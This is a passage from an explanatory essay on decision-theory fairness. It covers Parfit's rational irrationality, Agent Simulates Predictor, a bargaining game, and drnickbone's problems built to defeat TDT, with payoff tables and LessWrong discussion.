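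A reply to the commenter proposes fixing a set of problems the agent might face, weighting each one, and passing the whole set to the decision theory. The example set contains a miniature Newcomb's problem with $1 and $1,000 at stake and a version of Omicron's game with $1,000,000 and $1,000,000,000 at stake. An agent who sees the miniature problem might really be playing it, in which case one-boxing earns $1,000 and two-boxing earns $1. She might also be a simulation inside the larger game, in which case two-boxing earns her real self an extra billion dollars. If she values every dollar equally, she should two-box unless the probability that the larger game is the real one is below about one in a million.

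On this approach, the theory no longer sorts problems into kinds and solves each one in isolation. What she should do in the miniature problem depends on which other problems she might be in, and the best overall plan gives up some payoffs to gain larger ones. This aim is reasonable and closer to the trade-offs Dai recommended, but it abandons the idea that one theory could be optimal on every problem separately.

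### Becoming the rewarded type

An agent who can't earn a reward by imitating another type might be able to become that type. Before she meets the alphabetical examiner, she could turn herself into someone who picks whatever comes first in the alphabet without weighing payoffs. A theory that recommended such changes at the right moments might solve unfair problems that a theory confined to imitation can't.

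*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the best-known case of this kind. A robber breaks into a house, orders the owner to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to shoot her children one by one unless he gets it within five minutes. The police would take fifteen minutes to arrive. If she hands over the gold, he may well kill the whole family anyway, because they could report his license plate number. If she refuses, he will probably kill a child to show he means it.

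The owner has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational, and she drinks it. She tells the robber that she loves her children and therefore asks him to kill them. When he tortures her, she says that it is agony and asks him to go on. He can't make her open the safe, and he has less reason to fear that she will write down his license plate number, so all he can do is run.

Parfit thinks any plausible theory of rationality would tell the owner to take the drug, even though she then behaves very irrationally. He calls her condition "rational irrationality". He rejects the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational.

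Another of his examples, closer to ordinary life, is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and believes that this is irrational because it is worse for her. But if her desire were weaker, her work would bore her, and her life would be worse on the whole. Someone who copied Kate's working hours without sharing her desire would get both the exhaustion and the boredom. Kate's reward depends partly on her motive, so a person who wants her kind of life would have to acquire her desire.

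The philosopher David Gauthier drew a different lesson from such cases. People who negotiate agreements can't always hide their intentions, so they do better if they really are trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for them to keep their promises, even when they know doing so will be worse for them. Parfit (2001) replies that it could be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to cause ourselves to have it, but still irrational to act on it.

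Which of them is right about the later acts doesn't affect a comparison of payoffs. The comparison depends on whether the original theory gets credit for money that the changed agent earns. Parfit offers a reason to give it credit. If a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient stays and dies, the doctor's advice is not at fault. By the same reasoning, if a theory implies that its followers should become a different type of agent, the losses of those who could have changed and didn't shouldn't count against it.

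The owner's plan works because the robber sees her after the drug has taken effect. If he had been following instructions from a partner who had studied her character a week earlier, and had ignored everything she did that night, the drug would have left her in the same danger and unable to think.

The case of the alphabetical examiner shows the same thing with exact times. Suppose the examiner reads the agent's procedure at noon and the agent chooses at one o'clock. If the agent turns herself into a purely alphabetical agent at eleven, the examiner finds the favoured type and pays her $10 when she picks X. If she makes the same change at half past twelve, she still picks X for the approved reason, but she gets nothing because the examiner found an agent who weighed payoffs at noon.

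The successful change at eleven causes the examiner to pay, so a CDT agent would make it too. If we describe the problem as starting at eleven, with "change" and "don't change" as the options, the payoff depends on what the agent does, and any agent who is able to change can collect it. The combined theory wins, but this problem is also fair.

A reliable forecast can have the same effect as a later inspection. Suppose the examiner decides at noon whether to pay, based on a reliable forecast of the procedure the agent will be using at one o'clock. An agent who will predictably change her procedure at half past twelve gets the $10, because the forecast describes her as she will be after the change. A CDT agent who first hears of the examiner at a quarter past twelve won't change, because by then nothing she does can affect the decision. The examiner foresees this and doesn't pay her. An FDT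 agent can treat the forecast as depending on the same reasoning that leads her to change, so she changes and gets paid.

Changing how she decides doesn't help an agent if the examiner pays her based on how she decided at the start. One examiner might pay only agents who began as alphabetical agents, and another only agents who began by weighing payoffs. An agent can't have begun as both, so she earns less than some other agent on at least one of the two problems.

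Even when the timing is right, the agent may have trouble changing back. Someone who becomes purely alphabetical to please the examiner at noon will do badly in the afternoon if the best option starts with Z. She could make her new procedure expire, as Parfit's drug wears off, but an examiner who reads the whole procedure will see the time limit and know that she is not a purely alphabetical agent. She would need something outside herself to change her back, such as a friend who has agreed to restore her old procedure at two o'clock.

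## Agent Simulates Predictor, where the way an agent computes matters

Gary Drescher, who also devised the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, proposed Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) in April 2010. He distilled it from versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had been discussing. The boxes and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. She can't simulate the agent in detail, so she relies on general knowledge of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. Events then unfold as follows:

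1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what the forecast is.
2. The forecast now has probability 1, whichever act the agent considers. She stops treating it as something that depends on her own decision.
3. With the contents of box B settled, two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one, so she takes both.
4. The predictor can't follow the simulation, but she knows that the agent will run one and how a UDT agent reasons afterwards. She concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves box B empty.

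The agent leaves with $1,000. A much simpler agent, which always takes only box B and never simulates anyone, is easy to predict and leaves with $1,000,000.

Every prediction in the story is correct, although some readers have found the set-up contradictory because the forecast depends on the agent while the agent treats it as fixed. The agent's simulation correctly shows the predictor forecasting two-boxing, and the agent takes both boxes. She loses the million because she stops treating the forecast as dependent on her reasoning once she knows it.

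A proof-based version of the problem makes the predictor's reasoning exact. The agent lists every proof up to some length M and takes the act for which she has proved the highest payoff. The predictor lists proofs only up to a much shorter length N, but also assumes as an axiom that the agent's proof system never proves a contradiction.

Let X be the amount in box B. The predictor knows that the agent has time to simulate her and will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + $1,000. To take one box anyway, the agent would need another proof that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000. The agent's system would then have proved that one-boxing pays two different amounts. The extra axiom rules this out, so the predictor concludes, without first working out X, that the agent will take both boxes.

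*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes a pair of cases in which the details matter more than the agent's greater computing power. Both the agent and the predictor have oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions no ordinary program can settle, such as whether a given program will ever stop. One of them has the stronger oracle and the other has the stronger axioms.

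An agent with stronger axioms than the predictor can prove that whatever the predictor concludes about her will be true, but she can't work out what it will conclude. She proves that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box. The predictor foresees this and fills box B.

When the agent has the stronger oracle, she can work out the predictor's forecast. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, the agent will prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and take both. If the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent will prove that taking both pays $1,000 and again take both. The predictor considers both cases, so she forecasts two-boxing and leaves box B empty.

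The agent does well when she knows that the forecast will match her choice, and badly when she knows the forecast itself before choosing. Something has gone wrong if she proves that one-boxing pays nothing, when an agent who predictably took one box would have received $1,000,000. This is true even if one could defend taking both boxes on the grounds that an agent with the weaker axioms can't prove that the predictor is reliable.

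### A bargaining game

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a player's ability to predict costs her money more directly. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number she wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. For example, players who write 4 and 3 get $4 and $3, but players who both write 6 get nothing.

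A human plays against a UDT agent who can simulate him perfectly. He doesn't know how UDT works, but he has heard that UDT agents are very good at prediction, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to foresee it. She does, and she writes 1 because that gets her $1 and any other number gets her nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. They credit the game to Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, the 2019 discussion with Chris Leong, Dai says this citation looks wrong. As far as Dai knows, Dai was the first to come up with the game.

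The agent gains by ignoring what she foresees only if doing so changes what the other player writes. Suppose she resolves to write 5 whatever she foresees. A human who knew this would also write 5, because a higher number would get him nothing, and each would receive $5. But some humans write 9 out of habit, however the agent plans to respond, and against them her resolution costs her the $1 she could have had. If she instead resolves to write 9, she gets $9 when the other player expects this and writes 1, but two agents with this resolution get nothing when they meet.

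Dai considers a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real-world problem. Dai thinks ASP qualifies because it captures something essential about real bargaining, just as Newcomb's problem captures something about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Leong replied that predictive power sometimes harms people who have to deal with others. In some games, a player who becomes too rational gives the others a reason to get rid of her. Leong calls that unfair, but accepts it as a part of life that we have to cope with.

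### Why people disagree about whether ASP is fair

The predictor in ASP fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box, as in Newcomb's problem, whichever decision theory the agent uses. The simulating agent takes both boxes, so on this view its payoff depends on its choice.

But two agents who both take only box B can get different amounts because of how they compute. The predictor can forecast the choice of an agent that follows a simple rule, but may be wrong about one that reaches the same choice through a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. Leong raised this difficulty in the 2019 discussion. ASP is therefore unfair under the definitions that look only at decisions, policies or behaviour.

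How much the agents get also depends on what the predictor does when she can't reach a conclusion, which the usual description of ASP leaves open. In the comments on his own post, cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, guesses that she should then leave box B empty. If she filled it instead, the results would be quite different:

| Agent | Predictor leaves box B empty when unsure | Predictor fills box B when unsure |
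|---|---|---|
| Takes one box by a simple rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Simulates the predictor and predictably takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes one box after a calculation the predictor can't follow | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes after a calculation the predictor can't follow | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor leaves the box empty when unsure, only agents simple enough to predict can earn the million. If the predictor fills the box when unsure, the agent who does best is one whose reasoning the predictor can't follow. An agent told only that the predictor has limited computing power doesn't know whether to be easy or hard to predict. The rest of this discussion of ASP assumes that the predictor leaves the box empty when unsure.

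Other participants in the 2019 discussion distinguish fair from unfair problems differently. One counts ASP as fair when the game is repeated and the predictor learns from earlier rounds, because then all that matters is the agent's policy. Another objects mainly to physically impossible predictors, such as a Newcomb predictor that is never wrong. By that standard, ASP is less objectionable than many versions of Newcomb's problem, since its predictor is weaker than the agent and reasons from general knowledge, as people do about each other.

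### Three classes of problems on which UDT does well

In the same discussion, cousin_it gave a more formal answer. He said he had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player extensive-form games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. He regards these classes as basically equivalent, and ASP belongs to none of them.

An extensive-form game is a tree. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which has a payoff. Chance picks the branch at some branching points, and the player picks it at the others. The player's decision points come in groups called information sets, and she knows which set she is in but not which point in it. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff for the whole tree.

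A tree for Newcomb's problem has one decision point for the predictor's reasoning about the agent and another for the agent's actual choice. Both are in the same information set, so the agent has to treat them alike. With a perfect predictor, taking one box at both points leads to $1,000,000, and taking both boxes at each leads to $1,000.

cousin_it lets the player make a fresh random choice at each decision point. The researcher Scott Garrabrant points out in the comments that this assumption can matter. If a predictor simulates an agent and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she won't pick, a deterministic agent never gets the dollar. An agent with a coin that the predictor can't foresee gets it half the time. So the best result on some trees depends on whether the agent can randomise, which is itself a fact about how she works.

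According to cousin_it, the tree model can't capture ASP because "logical uncertainty is the whole point of ASP". Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the result of a long calculation. A tree records what the player has observed at each point, but not how long she needs to work something out.

One commenter, lackofcheese, drew a tree for ASP anyway. He argued that an agent who can simulate the predictor is in the same position as one whose boxes are transparent. An agent who always takes one box gets $1,000,000, and one who always takes both gets $1,000. An agent who does whatever the predictor forecast gets one of those two amounts.

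The remaining policy is to do the opposite of the forecast. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing, this agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If she forecasts two-boxing, the agent takes only the empty box B and gets nothing. Let y be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for this agent. The agent expects y × $1,001,000, which is more than $1,000,000 only if y is above 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. Otherwise, the best policy is to always take one box.

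cousin_it replied that logical uncertainty has to be faced directly, not left unspecified behind a diagram. He also doubted that every predictor could work out every true statement about the agent. The tree identifies a good policy for ASP, but it takes for granted that the predictor can tell which policy the agent has, and a predictor with little computing power may be unable to.

Halting oracles remove running time from the problem in a different way. Soares and Fallenstein describe a form of UDT that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy that provably leads to each one, and returns the first such policy it finds. An ordinary program could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, but a program with a halting oracle can determine at once that there isn't one. In this setting, no agent is too slow to find an answer or to follow another agent's calculation.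 The formulas of provability logic, which express what a system can prove, don't include running time either.

ASP can return even here if the agent and the predictor have unequal powers, as when the agent has the stronger oracle. cousin_it had not managed to define any class of fair problems using ordinary programs, which take time to run and have no oracle. He agreed with Leong that ASP doesn't seem fair "in spirit", and left open the search for a better class.

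### A combined theory that tries to win ASP

A combined theory could use UDT for most problems and a simple rule, "take only box B", for ASP. Whether this works depends on the order of the agent's steps. Suppose the predictor can follow the first 1,000 steps of the agent's reasoning, and the agent needs 5,000 steps to simulate the predictor. The agent can recognise ASP from its description in 50 steps and apply the simple rule in another 10.

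In the winning order, the agent classifies the problem first. She recognises ASP after 50 steps, consults the simple rule, and settles on box B after 60. The predictor can follow all these steps and therefore fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent may still simulate the predictor afterwards, as long as the result can't change her choice.

In the losing order, the agent collects all the information she can before classifying the problem. After 5,000 steps she knows the forecast. The remaining choice looks like one between known sums of money, so she classifies the problem as ordinary and takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow the 5,000 steps, but she knows that the agent's procedure first works out the forecast and then treats it as settled. The predictor therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

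Classifying the problem first can still fail if it takes too long. If the agent spends 3,000 steps checking for unusual variants of ASP before consulting the simple rule, the predictor can't follow her reasoning and leaves box B empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, $1,000 less than she would have got by simulating the predictor and taking both. The classification step therefore has to be as easy to predict as the rule it leads to.

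So Dai's construction can work on ASP, even though the predictor responds to how the agent computes. A combined theory contains many parts that the predictor couldn't follow, but the predictor only has to follow the short computation that produces the choice.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a more general method that doesn't need a special rule for ASP. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. She runs it briefly and chooses a policy based on its early beliefs. Then she runs it for much longer and uses what she learns as the policy directs. In ASP, the predictor has enough time to simulate the choice of policy, but not everything that follows. The agent can see this from the inductor's early beliefs, so she chooses the policy of taking one box and keeps to it when she later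 works out the forecast.

The agent's best policy depends on how the predictor responds to uncertainty. If the predictor fills box B whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take one box with a probability just above 95% and both boxes the rest of the time. The agent then expects almost $1,000,050. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to the probability of one-boxing, each extra percentage point adds $10,000 to box B and costs the agent only $10 from box A, so the agent should always take one box.

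It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose her policy. If she chooses too early, her beliefs may be too chaotic to support a sensible choice, but if she waits too long, she already knows the forecast. *Predictable Exploration* describes the same tradeoff, in which running the inductor for less time makes an agent more predictable but less intelligent.

No single stopping point suits every problem. For example, someone may ask the agent for money because a hard-to-compute mathematical fact turned out one way. If it had turned out the other way, he would have rewarded her, but only if she was the sort of agent who would pay when asked. To benefit from being that sort of agent, she has to choose her policy before she can work out the fact. If the fact were easy to compute instead, she would have to choose very early, and the beliefs she relies on for every other problem would be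 worse.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers no principled rule for balancing these drawbacks, and calls the method "just a dirty trick". It also describes a problem that the method probably can't solve, whatever the stopping point. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but not if she crosses because she thinks it best. According to a proof sketch in the post, an agent whose early stage keeps getting longer will eventually decide against crossing except as an experiment, and so will never cross safely.

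### Fairness as what a program can win

By Leong's wider standard in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, a problem that rewards running time can still be fair if some program can work out what each option pays and then take the best one. Without the requirement to work out the payoffs first, almost any problem would count as fair, since some program would happen to give the best answer. A problem where an examiner pays only programs that never compare payoffs fails Leong's test, because a program loses the money by working out what she pays. ASP passes if the agent can work out that predictable one-boxing pays best, and choose it, while the predictor can still follow the agent's reasoning.

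But a winning program for each problem doesn't guarantee one program that wins on all of them. Imagine two versions of Leong's problem about short and long programs, in which a program counts as short if it answers within 100 steps:

| Program | Reward in the problem that favours A | Reward in the problem that favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Short, outputs A | $10 | $0 |
| Short, outputs B | $0 | $10 |
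| Long, outputs A or B | $6 | $6 |

If a program needs 150 steps to find out which of the two problems it faces, it can't use that information to choose a quick answer. A program that always outputs A at once gets $10 in one problem and nothing in the other, and a program that always outputs B at once gets the reverse. A slow program gets $6 in both. If the two problems are equally likely, the slow program is the best choice, because a quick one averages only $5. Yet on each problem the slow program earns $4 less than a program written for that problem alone.

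If a program can tell the problems apart in only 30 steps, it can get $10 in both. The pair is then fair in Leong's sense, even though the rewards haven't changed.

A program that tests for each kind of problem in turn soon runs out of time. It can distinguish more kinds if each test divides the remaining ones in half. If each test takes 20 steps and the final answer takes 10, the program can separate 16 kinds with four tests and still answer in time, after 90 steps. With 17 kinds, at least one needs a fifth test, and the answer then comes after 110 steps, which is too many to count as short.

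The same arithmetic suggests that classification needn't take much of the agent's time in ASP. If the predictor can follow 1,000 steps, the agent has time for 49 such questions, enough to separate more than 500 trillion kinds of problem. Few real collections of problems divide so neatly, and the agent has to know in advance which questions to ask. Still, the time spent on classification becomes a serious problem mainly when the limit is tight. If the predictor could follow only 60 steps, the agent would have time for two questions and could separate only four kinds.

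On Leong's scale of fairness by degree, ASP is therefore fairer with a predictor who can follow 1,000 steps than with one who can follow only 60. An agent with time left can even examine the philosophical assumptions behind her choice, while one who has used all her time on classification has to act on her first answer.

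## Problems built to defeat one particular theory

The examples of mind readers who pay only followers of CDT or only followers of FDT generalize to any theory X. One mind reader gives $1,000,000 to every agent who follows X, and another gives it to every agent who doesn't. Every agent misses one of the payments, so no theory is optimal on all unfair problems.

Agents who follow a combined theory also collect from only one of the mind readers. They collect from the first if X is the combined theory itself, and from the second if X is one of its components, such as CDT. An agent who consults CDT on some problems is not a CDT agent. If an agent is equally likely to meet either mind reader, she expects $500,000 whatever theory she follows, so the pair gives no reason to prefer one theory to another.

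In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), LessWrong user drnickbone describes two problems on which TDT agents do worse than CDT agents. Both look at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, so they challenge the hope that a theory can be optimal on all fair problems, even if not on unfair ones.

### Boxes filled by simulating someone else

For comparison, drnickbone starts with an openly unfair problem called Discrimination. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor leaves box B empty if she detects that the agent runs TDT, and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. A TDT agent may as well take both boxes, and gets $1,000. A CDT agent also takes both and gets $1,001,000.

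In Problem 1, the predictor, who is known to be truthful, says that before the agent entered the room, she simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She doesn't examine the actual agent. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

A TDT agent takes only box B, reasoning as she would in Newcomb's problem. The simulated agent runs the same decision procedure, so it made the same choice she will make. One-boxing pays her $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes because she can't change what is in them. An EDT agent can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so she knows box B is full and also takes both.

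| Agent | Discrimination | Problem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | Takes both, gets $1,000 | Takes only B, gets $1,000,000 |
| CDT agent | Takes both, gets $1,001,000 | Takes both, gets $1,001,000 |
| Agent who always takes only box B | Gets $1,000,000 | Gets $1,000,000 |

In Discrimination, the TDT agent and the CDT agent take the same boxes but get different amounts, which never happens in Problem 1. The simulated agent took one box, so box B is full for everyone, and any agent gets $1,000,000 for taking it alone or $1,001,000 for taking both.

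The payoff in Problem 1 depends only on the act, so the problem appears to be fair even in the narrowest sense, that of Yudkowsky's action-determined class. It is therefore not surprising that CDT does well on it.

The TDT agent has not made a mistake she could correct. If TDT recommended taking both boxes, the simulated agent would have taken both, and every TDT agent would leave with $1,000. One-boxing is the best policy TDT can have, but it still pays $1,000 less than other agents get. The gap can be much larger. If box A holds $999,000, TDT agents still take only box B for $1,000,000, while everyone else can leave with $1,999,000.

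Taken literally, the predictor's announcement that she has already run the simulation leads to a regress. The simulated agent hears it too, so if the predictor is truthful, she must have run an earlier simulation, and another before that. She can avoid this by telling every agent that either she has already run the simulation or the agent is the simulated one. A CDT agent knows it isn't the simulated TDT agent, but a TDT agent can't be sure, so some commenters conclude that the two don't really face the same problem.

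drnickbone also asks whether a TDT agent who expects to meet this predictor should turn herself into a CDT agent first. That would be awkward for TDT, which is supposed to make such changes unnecessary. The answer depends on when the simulation starts. If the predictor simulates a TDT agent who is already in the room, an agent who changed beforehand can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. If the simulation also covers the time when the agent is deciding whether to change, the simulated agent changes too and takes both boxes. Box B is then empty, and the real agent gets $1,000.

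A defender of TDT might complain that Problem 1 rewards irrationality, since the extra $1,000 goes to people with a worse theory. But causal theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem, as drnickbone points out. Anyone who rejects the complaint about Newcomb's problem needs a reason to accept it about Problem 1.

### The prize in the box TDT is least likely to pick

TDT loses only a little in the usual version of Problem 1, but it can lose nearly everything in Problem 2. The agent may take only one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent facing this problem and put the money in the box that the simulated agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the one with the lowest number.

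A TDT agent's probabilities of picking each of the ten boxes add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 10%. The money is in the box she is least likely to pick, so she finds it at most 10% of the time. She reaches 10% only if she picks every box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and her expected winnings are $100,000.

An agent who follows any other theory can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to 0.1%, while the other agent still wins every time.

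Problem 2 is fair for the same reason as Problem 1. The predictor doesn't examine the agent making the choice, so Box 1 pays $1,000,000 to anyone who takes it, including the one TDT agent in ten who does, and the other boxes pay nothing.

### A version for every theory

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* points out that Problem 2 works against any theory. The predictor simulates an agent who follows theory X and hides the money in the box that agent is least likely to choose. Followers of X then win at most 10% of the time. An agent with a different theory and enough computing power can simulate a follower of X and find the box. If the follower of X picks evenly, an agent who always takes box 1 also wins, without any computing power or understanding of the problem, which shows that X isn't optimal on it.

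Problem 1 doesn't generalise in the same way. If the predictor simulates a CDT agent, that agent takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves box B empty. CDT then gets $1,000, and no theory could get more.

Problem 2 does work against CDT. To find the money, a CDT agent has to work out which box a CDT agent is least likely to take. If she becomes certain that the money is in box 1, she takes box 1, but then the simulated agent did too, so the money is somewhere else. Her reasoning never settles on a box, and however she ends up choosing, she can't win more than 10% of the time.

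An agent using a combined theory can win the version built from TDT. It recognises the problem, follows a rule to take box 1, and gets the money. But the predictor can also build a version from the combined theory. Recognising this version doesn't help, because the simulated agent recognises it too and follows the same rule. If the rule is to take box 1, the simulated agent always does so, the other nine boxes tie at zero, and the money goes into box 2. If the rule is to take box 2, the money goes into box 1. The agent does best by picking evenly among the ten boxes, which wins 10% of the time.

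The commenter suggests that this may rule out a best decision theory "no matter how meta you get" and compares the argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved, if a program can list the axioms and they are strong enough. Adding that statement as an axiom doesn't complete the system, because the enlarged system leaves another true statement unproved.

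Another commenter explains the parallel. We can always patch a theory by adding the right answer to the problem built to defeat it, but then a new problem can be built to defeat the patched theory. According to the commenter, no computable theory can contain the right answers to all such problems.

The version of Problem 2 built from the combined theory violates the fourth premise of Dai's argument without being openly unfair. A combined theory written for a fixed list of problems may still win on all of them, including versions of Problem 2 built from TDT, CDT and EDT.

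drnickbone's argument is informal, and relies on TDT being precise enough for a predictor to simulate, though a later construction in provability logic makes the idea exact. Some commenters accept the argument but deny that it puts all theories on a level. If every theory fails the version built from it, one theory might still do better than the others on everything else. Others think the practical question is which of these problems people or machines are likely to meet. If nearly all predictors simulate TDT agents, the version built from TDT matters more than the rest.

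### Excluding these problems as unfair

The obvious reply is to tighten the definition of fairness. One commenter suggests calling a problem unfair if it simulates a particular decision theory rather than the agent who is choosing. Problems 1 and 2 would then be unfair, but Newcomb's problem would still be fair because its predictor simulates whoever is choosing.

The same commenter objects that a predictor might run a calculation that never mentions TDT but is equivalent to simulating a TDT agent. To apply the rule, we would have to recognise all such calculations, but no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output. We could recognise the simple cases, but someone could disguise the same problem well enough to get past any test.

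Some variants of Problem 1 don't single out TDT. In one, the predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. A TDT agent takes one box and expects $500,000, while a CDT agent takes both and expects $501,000.

This table gives the average payoff to followers of one theory, depending on what their own theory and the other theory recommend:

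| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Own theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers get $499,000 more if it recommends one-boxing, whatever the other theory recommends. A commenter therefore says that CDT is making a stupid mistake and just happens to lose less from it than TDT does. CDT agents would be richer if CDT recommended one-boxing. But even by two-boxing they get more than TDT agents, so TDT is not optimal on this problem, even though it couldn't improve its own result.

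In another variant, the predictor simulates an agent drawn at random from a large population. Suppose 10% of the population follow TDT and the rest take both boxes. TDT agents take one box and expect $100,000, because taking both would leave them with $1,000. CDT agents, who take both, expect $101,000. The problem's description needn't name any theory.

In a similar variant of Problem 2, the predictor forecasts which agents will exist, simulates a sample of them, and hides the money where they are least likely to look. If TDT becomes popular because it is a good theory, the predictor will unintentionally hide the money from TDT agents.

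One commenter proposes a different definition, which doesn't require identifying the agent's decision theory. A problem is fair if, for each option, the agent would get the same payoff whether she chose it in her usual way or by tossing a coin that the predictor can forecast perfectly. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor forecasts the coin as accurately as the agent's reasoning.

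Problem 1 fails this test. A TDT agent who takes both boxes because of a coin toss gets $1,001,000, because the simulated agent still followed TDT and took one box. If TDT had led her to take both, she would get $1,000.

The commenter soon noticed that the definition also excludes some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In these versions, the other prisoner stays silent only if the agent's silence depends on a prediction of what that prisoner will do. An agent who stays silent because of a coin toss then gets a longer sentence than one who stays silent because of such a prediction. Many people who use the definition would want to keep these cases, since TDT is partly meant to let agents who can predict each other cooperate.

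### Choosing at random

Randomising helps in simpler problems of this kind. In Garrabrant's example, a predictor puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts the agent won't pick. Tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee is optimal, because no agent facing that predictor can win more than half the time.

Problem 2 takes randomising into account. A TDT agent already picks at random, which is why she wins as often as 10% of the time. Other agents can then use the tie-breaking rule to work out where the money is.

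One commenter suggests weakening the predictor so that she can only run the simulation many times and count the results. In a million runs, an agent who picks evenly will take each box about 100,000 times, but the counts will typically be off by a few hundred, so chance determines which box has the lowest count. A CDT agent who hasn't seen the counts can't work out which box it is, so her chance of winning also falls to 10%.

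drnickbone answers that the predictor could read the simulated agent's program and prove that the probabilities are equal. Another possibility is for her to treat the counts as tied unless they differ by more than chance would explain. With either method, the money goes back into box 1. The second gives TDT agents a little room, because they can favour box 1 by too small a margin for the predictor to detect, but this raises their chance only slightly above 10%.

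The first method can also fail. The simulated agent may keep using the random numbers it has drawn to decide how many more to draw, without limit, and there may be no easy proof that its probabilities are equal. So whether TDT does worse than CDT depends both on how the agent chooses and on what the predictor can prove about a randomising agent.

### Splitting a theory's followers

Another suggestion is to divide TDT agents into two types, A and B, using one random bit in each agent's program. In Problem 2, type A always takes box 1 and type B always takes box 2. If the predictor simulates a type A agent, the other nine boxes tie at zero chance of being taken, and the money goes into box 2. If she simulates a type B agent, the money goes into box 1.

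A TDT agent who doesn't know which type the predictor simulated has a 50% chance of being the other type and finding the money. A CDT agent doesn't know either, so she can't do better than 50%. Splitting TDT agents into two types raises their chance from 10% to 50% and lowers everyone else's from 100% to 50%.

Small changes to the problem undo this. Suppose the predictor simulates a TDT agent many times, each time starting before the random bit is set. The simulated agents take boxes 1 and 2 about equally often and never take the others, so the predictor puts the money in box 3. Real TDT agents of both types then get nothing, while a CDT agent who knows how the predictor works takes box 3 and gets the money.

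The predictor can also reveal the simulated agent's exact program. An agent with the same program knows that any fixed choice will fail, so her best option is to pick a box at random, with equal probability for each, which gives her a 10% chance of success. Agents with any other program can succeed by taking box 1. This difference may protect TDT agents as a group, but the predictor can still build such a problem from any individual program.

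There is a more elaborate scheme that sometimes works much better. Every TDT agent gets an unlucky number from 1 to 10, calculated from her program. Suppose the predictor picks one TDT agent, tells everyone her program, and simulates her many times. In each simulation, that agent also hears the program of some other TDT agent, picked at random. The agents follow a simple plan:

1. If the agent hears about a program with a different unlucky number from hers, she takes the box with that number.
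2. If the numbers match, she nearly always takes that box, but very occasionally takes another.

Over many simulations, the simulated agent takes the box with her own unlucky number slightly less often than any other box. The money goes into that box, and a real TDT agent who has heard the simulated agent's program takes it almost every time. This works only if the simulated agent hears about different programs. If she hears only about her own, a real agent with the same program again has at most a 10% chance of getting the money.

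For Problem 1, drnickbone considers a strategy in which a TDT agent takes both boxes if it can prove that it isn't the simulated agent, and otherwise takes one. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs that differ only in a comment giving their names, and the predictor reveals that the simulated agent was Alice. Alice has to take one box. Bob can see that he isn't Alice, so he takes both and gets $1,001,000. If the predictor reveals only that the simulated agent was a TDT agent, neither Alice nor Bob can prove that they weren't simulated, so both take one box.

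Agents who look for differences between themselves might stop cooperating. If Bob can treat Alice's choice as separate from his own in Problem 1, he might do the same in the prisoner's dilemma and confess. TDT agents would then split into small groups, cooperating only with exact copies of themselves.

One commenter thinks a good version of TDT can avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each face a program identical to their own except for the name, so their situations match and they can expect to choose alike. In Problem 1, the simulated Alice hears about her own program, while Bob hears about someone else's, so he can take both boxes without implying that Alice would too. Whether two agents can expect to choose alike therefore depends on their situations as well as the procedure they run.

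### Opponents who read each other's programs

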